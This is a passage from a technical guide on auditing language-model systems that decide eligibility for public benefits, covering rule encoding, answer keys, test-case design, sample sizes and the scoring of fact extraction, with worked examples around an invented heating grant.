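high_costs  = monthly medical costs > 300
under_1800  = monthly income <= 1800
under_2200  = monthly income <= 2200

income_ok   = under_1800 OR (high_costs AND under_2200)
eligible    = resident AND (old_enough OR disability) AND income_ok
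```

The applicant has $1,950 a month and medical costs of $390. She fails `old_enough` and `under_1800` and meets the other four criteria, so `income_ok` and `eligible` are both true.

Each line needs a third possible value, "unknown", for facts that the letter leaves out. An AND is false if any part is false, and an OR is true if any part is true, even if the other parts are unknown. Suppose the applicant doesn't say what period her $90 covers, so `high_costs` is unknown. With an income of $1,950, her eligibility is unknown too, and the system should abstain. With $1,700 she is eligible and with $2,300 she is ineligible, whatever her medical costs are. The auditor can therefore use the key to check both when a system should have asked for more information and when it asked unnecessarily.

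Two experts should write the code separately from the same sources, then run both versions on the same made-up applicants and investigate every difference in the results. Some differences will be slips, such as `>= 300` where the rule requires more than $300. Others will come from two reasonable readings of the law, and someone with authority over the programme has to choose between them. The experts should record each choice with the provision it concerns, the person who made it and the reason. The two versions can agree and still be wrong, since two people who learned the rules from the same manual may share its mistakes.

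### Terms that need judgment

More careful reading won't settle every difference. Many programmes excuse a missed deadline for "good cause", or count only "available income". Suppose the heating grant counted only available income, and $200 of the applicant's $1,950 went into an account that only her sister could use. If that money counts, she qualifies only if her medical costs are taken into account, but if it doesn't, her income is $1,750 and she qualifies without them.

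The experts can choose one interpretation of a term, which gives every case a single correct result. This works well when a regulation, a court or official guidance has already defined the term. Otherwise, the experts are choosing the meaning themselves, and a system that follows another lawful reading will lose points when its results differ from theirs.

Auditors can instead compute the result under each lawful reading and accept any of them. This is fairer to the system but may be too lenient. A system could count a sister's account for one applicant and ignore a similar one for the next, and both answers would pass. Auditors should also check that a single reading explains all of the system's answers.

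When the law leaves the decision to an official's judgment, the model should refer the case to a person, along with the facts that person will need. But referring every claim of good cause would make some applicants wait for no reason. Almost any official would excuse someone who was in hospital on the day of the deadline, and few would excuse someone who gave no explanation. A sensible key fixes the answer in clear cases like these and requires a referral for the rest, such as an applicant who blames a late bus.

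### Rules as code and the main objection to it

*Rules as code* means keeping an official version of the law in a form that computers can run. The idea goes back at least to *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), which translated much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language built from rules of the form "A if B and C". Under one such rule, a person is a citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect and one of their parents was a citizen or settled there at the time. To decide a case, the program breaks the question into smaller ones until it reaches facts that the user can supply.

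The act also contains vague terms, including "good character" and "reasonable excuse". For these, the program gave conditional answers, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. An answer key can do the same, for example by recording that the applicant is eligible if an official accepts her reason for applying late.

The team wrote the program by trial and error. They first coded who is a citizen, then found that a later subsection depends on which provision made the person a citizen. They also had to add a date to the word "parent", because under the act a man was the father only of his legitimate children, and a child could become legitimate when the parents married. Experts who code each section as they come to it should expect to rewrite earlier parts, and should read the whole law before treating the key as finished.

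Supporters of rules as code argue that writing a law as code exposes its gaps and ambiguities, and lets drafters test it on imaginary people before it takes effect. Officials who had helped draft the act made a similar point when Sergot and colleagues showed them the program. The team found less imprecision in the act than it had expected. Code is useful for an audit mainly because anyone can compare a line of it with the provision behind it.

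The objection is that code has to contain an answer even where the law has none, so the programmer settles the meaning without anyone noticing. For example, the act behind the British program does not state when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. It treats the baby as having been born in the country to a qualifying parent, which suggests citizenship from birth. The team instead used the date someone found the baby, because the date of birth might be unknown. This approximation was reasonable, and the team explained it in their article, but in a working government system few people would learn that a programmer had made the choice.

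The program also assumed that any statement it could not prove was false. The research project COHUBICOL lists this assumption in its notes on the article. In a benefits system, the same assumption would make an empty disability field count as a "no".

A caseworker who applies an unclear rule also has to choose a meaning, so the objection does not count against coding rules in general. But a programmer's choice affects every applicant. A written record of these choices lets lawyers and applicants dispute them. The objection is stronger for terms like "good cause", because the legislature probably left room for judgment deliberately, and replacing such a term with a fixed list of excuses changes the law.

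### How well language models write the code

A language model can draft the code in minutes. In *A Methodology for Using Large Language Models to Create User-Friendly Applications*, Ratna, Weeks and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the public web pages on Medicaid eligibility in Washington, North Dakota and South Carolina and had it write a program from them. One of the researchers then scored the code by how long it took to get it working: 2 if it needed no changes, 1 if the fixes took under three minutes, and 0 if they took longer. With the best settings, the Washington program needed no corrections, and each run cost between $0.07 and $0.23. But the researchers checked the code against the web pages, not the law, so code could still get full marks if it lacked an exemption that the page had left out.

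The Georgetown Beeck Center report on SNAP and Medicaid policy describes four experiments in which omissions were a persistent problem. In the first, researchers asked chatbots general eligibility questions. The answers averaged more than 4 out of 5 for being current and specific to the state, but only about 3 for completeness.

The researchers then gave GPT-4o official policy documents through *retrieval-augmented generation*, which searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. Average accuracy ranged from 4.2 to 5 across states and programmes, but average completeness ranged from only 1.7 to 3.2. In one of the worst answers, the model listed being 53 to 59 years old as a condition for getting SNAP in Georgia.

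For the third experiment, the researchers wrote a template of rules and asked GPT-4o to fill in the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. From its training alone, the model got every income and asset limit wrong. With passages from the policy manuals, it got nearly everything right. It gave the wrong value for how long Georgia approves benefits before a review, because the document collection lacked the relevant passage.

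In the last experiment, GPT-4o wrote code for the small part of Georgia's SNAP rules that determines whether an applicant must register for work. With a simple prompt, it produced a program that crashed because it used the applicant's school status without collecting it. Detailed instructions worked best, but the code was still only partly correct. Working in stages, from a summary to pseudocode to the program, lost details, although the researchers had expected it to improve the results. The pseudocode exempted every caregiver without checking whether they looked after a young child or someone incapacitated, and the final program did not run.

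The models are old and the researchers had no test cases written by policy experts, but the omissions are still a useful warning for anyone reviewing a draft. A reviewer who reads only the code can find every line correct and never notice a missing exemption. A safer method is to go through the law and locate the line of code that implements each provision.

### When the experts' key is wrong

LaborBench is a larger test, built from a reference work comparing the states' unemployment insurance laws. About half a dozen lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend roughly six months updating it each year. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the tables in this work into 3,700 questions and answers and tested five models, including versions of Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.67. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a system's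 "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds.

Some mistakes involved simple facts. Colorado and federal law both count someone as an employer if they employed a worker on 20 days, each in a different week. Gemini gave the correct threshold for Colorado but gave 20 weeks for federal law, although the two laws have almost the same wording.

Afane and colleagues revisited LaborBench in 2026 using 1,647 yes-or-no questions. Always answering yes to these would have matched the F1 of the best 2025 model, so that model's score was worse than it looks. Their tool, STARA, which gives a language model each provision along with the definitions and cross-references it depends on, answered 83% correctly. Two commercial products, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI, answered 64% and 58% correctly.

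The researchers then checked the 181 cases where STARA had found a law that was missing from the Labor Department's tables. In 135, the law existed and the government's lawyers had missed it. Many of the omissions concerned the grounds on which a state may let people keep benefits it overpaid. With the answers corrected, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the researchers looked for mistakes only where STARA and the lawyers disagreed. If both missed a law, STARA's answer still counts as correct.

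If specialists with six months can miss that many provisions, an agency should not trust a key that a single expert wrote. The result is also a reason to use a language model as an extra check on the experts, if the model is good enough. On three questions the researchers examined closely, seven of STARA's nine apparent false alarms turned out to be real laws. Only five of Westlaw AI's 47 did, so experts who followed up all of them would have wasted most of their time.

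### VERDICT and the encoding of clinical trial rules

Clinical trials have written entry criteria that resemble benefit rules, with conditions on age, diagnoses and test results. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (September 2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a trial. A language model splits the trial's criteria into single conditions and joins them in a logical formula. The model then searches the patient's record for the value of each condition. If the record has none, a written policy either supplies a default value or leaves the condition open.

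A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once, then makes the decision. It also finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision. Finally, the language model puts the result into words and lists any assumptions.

Suppose VERDICT decided eligibility for the heating grant, and an otherwise qualified applicant with an income of $1,950 a month did not mention medical costs. If no policy supplied a default, the solver would find that she could qualify with costs above $300, and VERDICT would label her eligible on that assumption. This makes sense for clinical trials, where staff examine patients before enrolling them, but a benefits agency should treat this result as an abstention.

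On 363 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT with GPT-5-mini agreed with the official judgments 84% of the time. Its F1 was 0.83, against 0.78 for the best system that used only a language model. The researchers traced all 59 disagreements by hand. In 31 of them, VERDICT and the official judgments had treated missing information differently, and only ten came from errors in encoding the criteria. An answer key should therefore specify what to conclude when a patient's record lacks the relevant information. The researchers call this choice a value judgment, because a strict policy puts patients with thin records at a disadvantage.

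Writing the policy down doesn't ensure a language model will follow it. Even with the policy in their prompts, two systems that used GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini reached the decision it required in only 65 to 68% of cases. Applying the policy to each condition before the model decided raised this to between 71 and 81%.

A clinician compared VERDICT's explanations with those of two other systems without knowing which system had produced each one. The clinician rated VERDICT's better in 13 of 16 comparisons with an earlier published system and tied in the other three. Against a carefully tuned prompt, VERDICT's were rated better in 11, tied in two and worse in three. This is only one clinician's opinion, and the more useful explanation is not necessarily the true one.

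The other test checked whether the stated reasons mattered to the decision. For each refusal, a language model rewrote the patient's record so that the reasons no longer applied, a separate check screened the rewrite, and the system decided again. VERDICT changed its decision in 84% of the cases that passed the check, while the other systems did so in 27 to 65%. But when a clinician reviewed 15 of the rewrites for VERDICT, only seven were valid. After adjusting for invalid rewrites, VERDICT's rate is 81% (95% confidence interval 56 to 95%) and the best other system's is 73%. That difference could be due to chance.

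The researchers also used a different language model to audit the encoding itself. They call a single test a "condition" and a whole eligibility statement, which may combine several conditions, a "criterion".

| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Conditions with the right meaning | 1,088 of 1,092 (99.6%) |
| Criteria that were fully correct | 328 of 348 (94.3%) |
| Decisions that encoding errors changed | 10 of 363 (2.8%) |

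Criteria were correct less often than conditions because most errors were in how the conditions were combined. Of the 20 faulty criteria, eight had the wrong nesting or if-then structure, seven mishandled a negation, four left out a condition and one changed a condition's meaning. If someone coded the heating grant's "60 or over OR receives a disability benefit" with AND instead of OR, both conditions would still be correct, but the criterion would be wrong.

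The share of changed decisions depends on the patients as well as the code. With that AND, the system would still approve a 63-year-old who receives a disability benefit and meets the other conditions, but it would refuse the 58-year-old. A faulty criterion does no harm to patients for whom it still gives the right result, but it applies to everyone considered for that trial, so one fault can change several decisions. The two percentages also come from different samples, the criteria from 40 trials and the decisions from the 363 pairs, so neither can be calculated from the other.

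The figures for conditions and criteria may be too high, because the judge followed lenient instructions and a language model may overlook mistakes that another one makes. The researchers also counted incomplete number ranges separately. In at least four trials, the code turned an age range such as "18 to 65" into "at least 18". The 2.8% comes from the researchers' own review of the 59 disagreements, so it leaves out any encoding error that happened to produce the official answer.

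The figure for whole criteria matters most for an answer key, because one faulty line can give the wrong result for every test case that depends on it. If each criterion had a 94.3% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a programme with 20 criteria would have only about a 31% chance of an error-free key. Stronger models should do better than GPT-5-mini, but for now an agency would do well to treat a model's draft as a third version to compare with the two that its experts wrote.

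## Choosing test cases and how many are needed

Most audits need both real files and invented cases. Real files are past applications that experts decide again from scratch, and a random sample of them shows how often a system goes wrong. Invented cases are better for finding which part of the rule it gets wrong.

### Real files

Real files contain what applicants send, such as a photo of a crumpled pay stub or a letter with a full page about a dispute with the landlord before any mention of income. A random sample of these files also has roughly the same mix of easy and hard cases as the whole caseload.

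Experts should decide these files without seeing the system's answer, because they might otherwise follow it. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) describes such an audit at British Columbia's cancer registry, where language models pick out the pathology reports that belong in the registry. Experts and models judged the same random sample, and the experts did not know how any software had classified a report. But the sample came only from reports that an older program had accepted, so the audit could not find tumours that program had missed. Similarly, an audit that samples only approved applications cannot find wrongful denials.

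Experts will disagree about some files, so two of them should decide each file separately and a third should settle the differences. If the first two disagree on 5% of files, the auditor will struggle to tell a system with a 1% error rate from one with 3%, because the correct answers are too uncertain.

Appeals are a good source of difficult files. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses contested decisions from CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. Each record includes the agency's reasons, the claimant's objections and the outcome. Like the Tennessee appeals, these files cannot show how common errors are.

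Privacy also limits which test cases an auditor can get. The cancer registry's reports identify patients, so Gondara and colleagues keep them private, and an outside auditor may be unable to get similar files from a benefits agency for the same reason. Removing names and addresses makes files easier to share but can remove evidence. Without an address, for example, nobody can check whether an applicant for the heating grant is a resident.

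### How to write invented cases

The auditor can avoid disputed answers by working backwards from the result:

1. Choose the result of every criterion, and compute the decision that follows.
2. Choose attribute values that produce those results.
3. Write the letter around the values, with varied wording, shuffled order and some irrelevant facts.

*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) used this method to generate 256 eligibility cases for an experiment on what happens inside a model.

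For the heating-grant applicant, the auditor would start by deciding that she is a resident, fails the age criterion, receives a disability benefit, has high medical costs and has an income between the two limits. She could then be 58, with medical costs of $390 a month and an income of $1,950. The letter might give the medical costs as "$90 a week", "$180 every two weeks" or "$390 a month". Shuffling the order of the facts matters because a system could otherwise do well by treating the last number as the income. The best irrelevant facts resemble relevant ones, such as her sister's age or her income last year.

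Starting with the results also lets the auditor control how often each combination occurs. The heating grant has four yes-or-no questions (residence, age, disability benefit and high medical costs) and three income bands (up to $1,800, over $1,800 and up to $2,200, and over $2,200), which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 combinations. Only nine lead to approval. If the auditor drew combinations at random with equal chances, a system that refused everyone would be right about 81% of the time. Testing about as many eligible as ineligible applicants would expose this failure, as would reporting wrongful denials and wrongful approvals separately.

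Someone who has not seen the planned values should then read each letter and write down the facts. If their list differs from the plan, the letter is faulty. This check is especially important when a language model writes the letters, since it might round a figure or invent a pension to make the story sound more natural.

The main weakness of invented letters is that they are often too tidy, giving every fact once in a clear sentence. The auditor can borrow phrasing from real letters, spread the facts over several documents, and include applicants who correct themselves halfway through. Some letters should omit a necessary fact. If the system can ask for it, the auditor needs a reply ready so the test can continue to a decision.

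### Coverage

*Coverage* describes how much of a rule the test cases exercise. An auditor could test all 48 combinations for the heating grant, but a programme with 20 independent yes-or-no criteria has more than a million. A much smaller set can still cover the parts where mistakes are likely if it contains:

- values on both sides of every threshold, including the threshold itself
- every route on its own
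- every exception, both when it applies and when it does not
- for every criterion, a pair of cases in which that criterion alone changes the decision.

A model can apply a rule wrongly at its threshold but correctly well above it. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on invented insurance rules that gave broader cover to projects worth £500 million or more. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected a claim for a project worth exactly £500 million but accepted the same claim at £800 million. The error had disappeared by April. The researchers' company, Aethis, develops a rules engine as an alternative to having models decide, so it has an interest in finding such failures. However, the test cases are published and anyone can rerun them.

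OpenSPP's *Testing eligibility rules*, a guide for users of open-source benefits software, also recommends testing a value exactly at the threshold, one just below it and a record with missing data. The guide's expected result for a person with no birthdate is exclusion, unless someone has set up the software to handle that case. A system that reads letters should usually abstain instead, because the applicant may have forgotten to mention their age.

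Cases in which a single criterion determines eligibility also help to reveal errors such as mistaking a sister's age for the applicant's, because no other criterion can lead the model to the right decision despite the mistake.

For the heating grant, the first eight cases below meet all four requirements. The other five catch some further misreadings of the rule and test abstention.

| Case | Resident | Age | Disability benefit | Monthly medical costs | Monthly income | Correct result | Purpose |
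|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 60 | no | $0 | $1,800 | eligible | age route alone, at both thresholds |
| 2 | yes | 59 | no | $0 | $1,800 | ineligible | only age differs from case 1 |
| 3 | yes | 59 | yes | $0 | $1,800 | eligible | disability route alone |
| 4 | no | 60 | no | $0 | $1,800 | ineligible | only residence differs from case 1 |
| 5 | yes | 60 | no | $0 | $1,801 | ineligible | just over the ordinary limit |
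| 6 | yes | 60 | no | $301 | $2,200 | eligible | exception applies, at the higher limit |
| 7 | yes | 60 | no | $300 | $2,200 | ineligible | exception just fails to apply |
| 8 | yes | 60 | no | $301 | $2,201 | ineligible | just over the higher limit |
| 9 | yes | 60 | yes | $0 | $1,800 | eligible | both routes at once |
| 10 | yes | 60 | no | $301 | $1,800 | eligible | exception applies but is unnecessary |
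| 11 | yes | 59 | no | $301 | $2,200 | ineligible | exception must not waive the age or disability condition |
| 12 | yes | 60 | no | $90, no period given | $1,950 | abstain | missing fact matters |
| 13 | yes | 60 | no | $90, no period given | $1,700 | eligible | missing fact does not matter |

A system that treats OR as AND will fail cases 1 and 3. One that drops the UNLESS clause will fail case 6, and one that treats "exceed $300" as "$300 or more" will fail case 7. The auditor should write several letters for each row, because a system may apply a threshold correctly to a monthly figure but not to a weekly one.

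A system's accuracy on these borderline cases does not measure its accuracy in practice. The auditor chose them because they are easy to get wrong, and few real applicants have an income exactly one dollar over the limit.

### How many random cases

Suppose an auditor draws 300 files at random from 100,000 decisions and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of finding no errors in 300 files would be (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%. The upper 95% bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%, or up to 1,000 wrong decisions out of the 100,000. When a sample contains no errors, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of files checked, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 files with no errors.

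When there are errors, the auditor should report a *confidence interval*, a range around the observed rate that allows for chance. A method for 95% intervals produces ranges that contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval works well even when errors are rare:

```
p = share of wrong decisions in the sample
n = number of cases
z = 1.96 for a 95% interval

middle     = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)
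half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

If a model makes 12 errors in 300 test cases, its observed error rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3–6.9%. If it makes 48 errors in 1,200 cases, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to 3.0–5.3%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many cases.

A perfect score on a small test can hide a serious problem. Several models correctly answered all 43 questions in one set about UK immigration rules, and Simpson and colleagues calculated an interval for their accuracy of 91.8 to 100%. Even if those questions had been a random sample of real cases, the models could have been wrong about one applicant in 12.

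Sometimes the aim is to show that a system performs about as well as experts. Gondara and colleagues used this formula to choose their sample:

```
N = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.96) / margin)² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy)
```

They expected their experts to be 98% accurate and would accept a difference of up to two percentage points, which gave a sample size of 1,506 reports. A one-point margin would require 6,024. The formula assumes that the experts and models judge separate sets of reports, so it probably overestimates the number needed when both judge the same ones. In a caseload of 100,000 applicants, a two-point margin would allow up to 2,000 more wrong decisions than the experts would make.

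These calculations also apply to each kind of decision separately. If 60 of the 300 random files are denials and all 60 are correct, almost 5% of all denials could still be wrongful. An auditor worried about wrongful denials should draw a larger sample from denials alone.

### Rare groups and weighting

The same problem affects small groups of applicants. Suppose that 500 of the 100,000 applicants have incomes between $1,800 and $2,200, where the medical exception can change the result. A random sample of 300 will contain one or two of them on average, and has a 22% chance of containing none. Two correct decisions are weak evidence that the system is accurate for this group, because even a system that was wrong about three-quarters of the group would get both right about 6% of the time.

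The auditor should therefore sample this group separately, perhaps taking 300 of the 500. Income fields on the application form can help find its members. The auditor should not rely on the incomes the system extracted, because anyone whose income it misread might be missing from the group.

To get an error rate for the whole caseload, the auditor then has to weight the results by the size of each group:

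| Group | Applicants | Files checked | Errors | Error rate | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income between the limits | 500 | 300 | 60 | 20% | 100 |
| Everyone else | 99,500 | 300 | 6 | 2% | 1,990 |
| Total | 100,000 | 600 | 66 | 2.1% (weighted) | 2,090 |

Without weighting, the auditor would report 66 errors in 600 files, or 11%, which is about five times too high. The weighted error rate is 2.1%, but the system fails one in five of the people for whom the exception matters, so the auditor should publish both the weighted rate and the rate for this group.

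### Repeated runs are not new cases

Running each case more than once helps measure consistency but adds little information about other applicants. If a system decides 30 cases correctly ten times each, the auditor has 300 correct answers. But if the system always gives the same answer to the same case, the auditor has learned about only 30 cases, and the upper bound on the error rate is 9.5% rather than 1%.

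Simpson and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 ten times on each of seven cases it had already failed, and it was wrong all 70 times. They calculated that its chance of success on a run was at most 4.19%. This is good evidence that those failures were not bad luck, but the figure applies only to those seven cases. A month later, the model under the same name got most of them right, so the figure no longer applied.

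When estimating an error rate, the auditor should average the results of the runs for each case and count each case once. Letters that give the same facts in different words also count as one case, since a system that applies the wrong income limit will probably fail all of them.

### SNAP quality control as a model

The US already audits benefits decisions on a large scale. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *SNAP Quality Control*, states review about 50,000 SNAP cases a year, and the department, which runs the programme federally, checks about half of them again.

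The federal rules in eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling* require each state to take one sample of households that receive benefits and another of decisions to deny, suspend or end them. The usual method is to pick a random starting point and then take cases at a fixed interval, such as every 50th case. A state that pays at least 60,000 households a month must review at least 2,400 of them a year, or 1,020 if it agrees not to use the sample size to dispute its error rate. A state with at least 5,000 denials and terminations a month must review at least 800 of them a year, or 680 under the same condition.

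Once the state has selected a household, it may not substitute another. This rule is worth copying because if an auditor replaces every illegible file with a clear one, the system will look better at reading than it is. The regulations do exclude some households from the start, including those under investigation for deliberately breaking the rules.

eCFR's *§ 275.12 Review of active cases* requires the reviewer to work out eligibility and the correct benefit again for each paid case. The reviewer reads the case record, interviews the household and checks its circumstances with other sources. USDA then combines the state and federal findings using regression, which can adjust the states' results based on the federal reviews.

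States can still distort the results of SNAP quality control reviews. USDA's *SNAP QC Update* gives an example of bias in which cases are examined more closely once a reviewer has found an error in them. An audit of a language model could easily have the same problem. If experts re-examine only the cases where they disagree with the system, as the researchers did with STARA, they will miss the mistakes they share with it. They should also re-examine a random sample of the cases where they agree.

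### What the SNAP error rate measures

USDA (2026) announced in June that the national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. The rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a percentage of all benefits paid. USDA left out errors of $57 or less unless the household was ineligible.

Suppose four eligible households each receive $300 a month. One should have received $200, another $380 and a third $280, while the fourth payment is correct. The first two errors, of $100 and $80, count towards the payment error rate, but the third, of $20, is too small to count. The rate is therefore $180 out of $1,200, or 15%, even though half of the households have an error that counts and three-quarters received the wrong amount. The 10.62% figure therefore does not mean that states decided about one case in ten incorrectly. The government also could not save the whole $10.1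 billion by eliminating errors, because the total includes money that households should have received but did not.

Using 10.62% as the human error rate that a language model has to beat would be unfair to caseworkers, because quality control reviewers see more information than the caseworker did. APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, points out that a decision can be correct when the caseworker makes it and count as an error months later. Some errors also cannot be detected from the file, so even a model that read every document perfectly would not remove them from the rate. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated using AI to check cases before payment, and assumed that it could detect a wage copied incorrectly from a pay stub but not a job the applicant had never mentioned.

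For a fairer baseline, the auditor can give the same files to caseworkers and to the system, and compare both sets of decisions with the experts'. The caseworkers should have as much time as usual.

USDA's payment error rate leaves out denials, suspensions and terminations, which USDA covers in a separate case and procedural error rate. In fiscal 2024, the payment error rate was 10.93% (USDA, 2025) and the case and procedural error rate was 43.81% nationally. USDA's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) lists rates from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia. Because this measure also includes procedural errors, many of these households may have been ineligible anyway. It does not measure how many people wrongly went without help, and an audit of an eligibility system should report that number separately.

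The payment error rate is not a measure of fraud either, since most of the errors are unintentional, and it misses masked errors.

### Public test cases

An auditor can start from existing test cases. The set closest to an eligibility audit is benefits-as-code, from jcatster7's *Rules-as-Code vs SLMs for US Benefits Eligibility*, published on GitHub to accompany a submission to the 2026 EAAMO conference on algorithms and access to opportunity. It has 199 invented cases from six US programmes: 44 for SNAP, 40 for Medicaid, 36 for Supplemental Security Income, 29 for the Earned Income Tax Credit, and 25 each for veterans' pensions and WIC, the food programme for women, infants and children.

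Two programs, one in Rust and one in Python, compute the expected results and agree to the cent on every case, which makes coding errors less likely. But the programs have files with the same names and may share one person's interpretation of the law, so an agency should still have its own experts check the results.

Answer keys can also go out of date quickly. Moving from the 2025 rules to the 2026 rules changes 33 of the 199 results, including three eligibility decisions. The project's main test produced 21,492 answers from language models, but these come from the same 199 cases, each given to three models in 36 ways per model.

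Simpson and colleagues published 225 cases on UK immigration, insurance and an invented law about spacecraft crews. Their collection also contains a set on benefits that they did not analyse. In the cases they did analyse, the models received the facts as labelled values, so the scores don't measure how well the models read free text. To test that, an auditor would have to write letters containing those facts.

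Public Benefits Bench tests a different skill, giving people advice about SNAP. It has 459 questions with marking guides that policy experts checked. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 76.93%, according to Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026). In an earlier comparison, letting models ask follow-up questions raised the average score from 28.2% to 52.7%, which is a good reason to test whether an eligibility system asks for missing facts. Results for individual topics are less reliable. Only six questions in the earlier comparison concerned overpayments and fraud, and a model that got three of them right would have a 95% interval of 19% to 81% for its accuracy.

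USDA also publishes data from its SNAP reviews. Chohlas-Wood describes records of real households' income, expenses and benefits, with the location and cause of each error and weights for estimating totals across a state's eligible caseload. The files omit households found ineligible, so an auditor cannot use them alone to test for wrongful approvals, and they contain data fields instead of letters. They can still help an auditor choose realistic combinations of values for invented cases and decide which kinds of mistake to test most.

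Anyone who uses a public set of test cases should change the names, values and wording before testing, because a model may have been trained on the original cases and reproduce the answers. Vals AI avoids some of this risk by keeping its questions private, but outsiders then cannot check whether the marking is right. An agency can publish a few of its own test cases and keep the rest private for the audit.

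## Testing whether the model reads the facts correctly

The auditor gives the system each test letter and compares the facts the system extracts with the verified facts. If the system normally returns only a decision, the auditor should have it list the facts too. That list may differ from what the decision was based on, so the auditor should compare the decisions as well.

### Scoring one attribute

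To score an attribute, the auditor needs more than a number. A system might record the medical costs of the heating-grant applicant, who spends $90 a week on prescriptions, like this:

| Part | Verified fact | System's output | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 90 | 90 | yes |
| Unit | dollars | dollars | yes |
| Period | week | month | no |
| Person | applicant | applicant | yes |
| Supporting passage | "$90 a week on prescriptions" | "$90 a week on prescriptions" | yes |

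An auditor who compared only the numbers would find no error, even though the system would deny her the grant. Scoring each part separately shows that the system found the right sentence but got the period wrong. The conversion to $390 a month also needs its own score, because a system can read "a week" correctly and then multiply by four.

Ordinary code can check that the quoted words appear in the letter, and a person can check that they support the value. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) reports a test on receipt text in which 49% of the extracted values were correct. Values whose source the software could locate were correct 35 percentage points more often than the rest. But a value can still be wrong when the quotation is genuine, as the table shows.

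Each attribute also needs its own rule for what counts as a match. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) requires an exact match for identifiers, allows a standard margin of 0.1% for amounts, and accepts different wordings of the same name. That margin would be too wide for the heating grant, because it would accept $2,201 in place of $2,200 and so miss an error that changes the decision.

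Measuring how similar two pieces of text look is even riskier. In *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026) found that this method scores $10,000.00 and $100,000.00 as highly similar because the strings differ by only one character.

The verified facts can be wrong too. When researchers used a language model to fill in forms from radiation-oncology notes, its answers matched the hospital's routine data 83.8% of the time. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports that about 7.5% of that routine data was inaccurate. An agency that takes its verified facts from old case files, without having experts reread the letters, could blame the model for a caseworker's typing errors.

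### Precision, recall and exact match

Suppose 60 of 100 letters give the applicant's medical costs. The system extracts 54 of these amounts correctly, gets four wrong and leaves two blank. It also supplies an amount for six of the 40 letters that don't mention one.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of the values it returned that are correct | 54 of 64, or 84% |
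| Recall | share of the values in the letters that it extracted correctly | 54 of 60, or 90% |
| Exact match | share of all letters where its output equals the verified fact, including correct blanks | 88 of 100, or 88% |

A system can get high precision by skipping difficult letters. If it returned only the ten easiest amounts and got them all right, its precision would be 100%, even though it missed 50 people's medical costs. Recall has the opposite weakness because it doesn't count the six invented amounts. Some public tests cannot detect invented values at all. One set of receipts has verified facts for only four fields, and *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) explains that its scoring leaves out anything a model returns for other fields.

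Exact match is misleading when most letters don't mention an attribute. If only five applicants in 100 had medical costs, a system that always left the field blank would score 95%. A similar problem affects accuracy figures for whole decisions. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, a meta-analysis, reports that AI tools identified eligibility criteria with 93% accuracy but only 80% recall.

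Researchers also define these measures differently. *From archive to resource* (2026) counts a wrong value as a false positive but not as a false negative, so the system in the example would have a recall of 96% (54 of 56). Hamotskyi and colleagues do the reverse, which would give the system a precision of 90% (54 of 60). The clearest way to report the results is to list the counts: 54 correct, four wrong, two missed and six invented. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) separates errors in the same way, with one measure each for wrong, invented and missing values.

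### From one attribute to a whole letter

The heating grant depends on five attributes. If a system reads each one correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it reads all five correctly in about 90% of letters (0.98^5) and misreads at least one attribute in the other 10%.

Errors in different fields are not always independent, so an auditor should count the fully correct letters directly rather than estimate their share from the accuracy per field. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) tested GPT-5 on financial news with seven fields to fill in. It got 94.9% of the fields right. If the errors were independent, 69% of the documents would have been fully correct, and the actual share was 70%. On documents with 56 kinds of personal information, it got 97.9% of the fields right. Independent errors would have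 left 30% of these documents fully correct, but 46% were, presumably because the errors were concentrated in the harder documents.

Only some misreadings affect the applicant. For example, reading $301 as $300 can make someone lose the grant, while reading $390 as $380 changes nothing. To find out which mistakes matter, the auditor can run the extracted values through the answer key and count how many criterion results and decisions change. The auditor should still report the harmless mistakes, because similar ones could affect an applicant closer to a threshold. The auditor should also separately compare misreading rates across groups of applicants, since some groups may be misread more often.

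### Seven common misreadings

Each row below describes a paired test. Everyone in the table is a resident, and the grant counts income before tax.

| Misreading | Text in the first version | Other facts | Change in the second version | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
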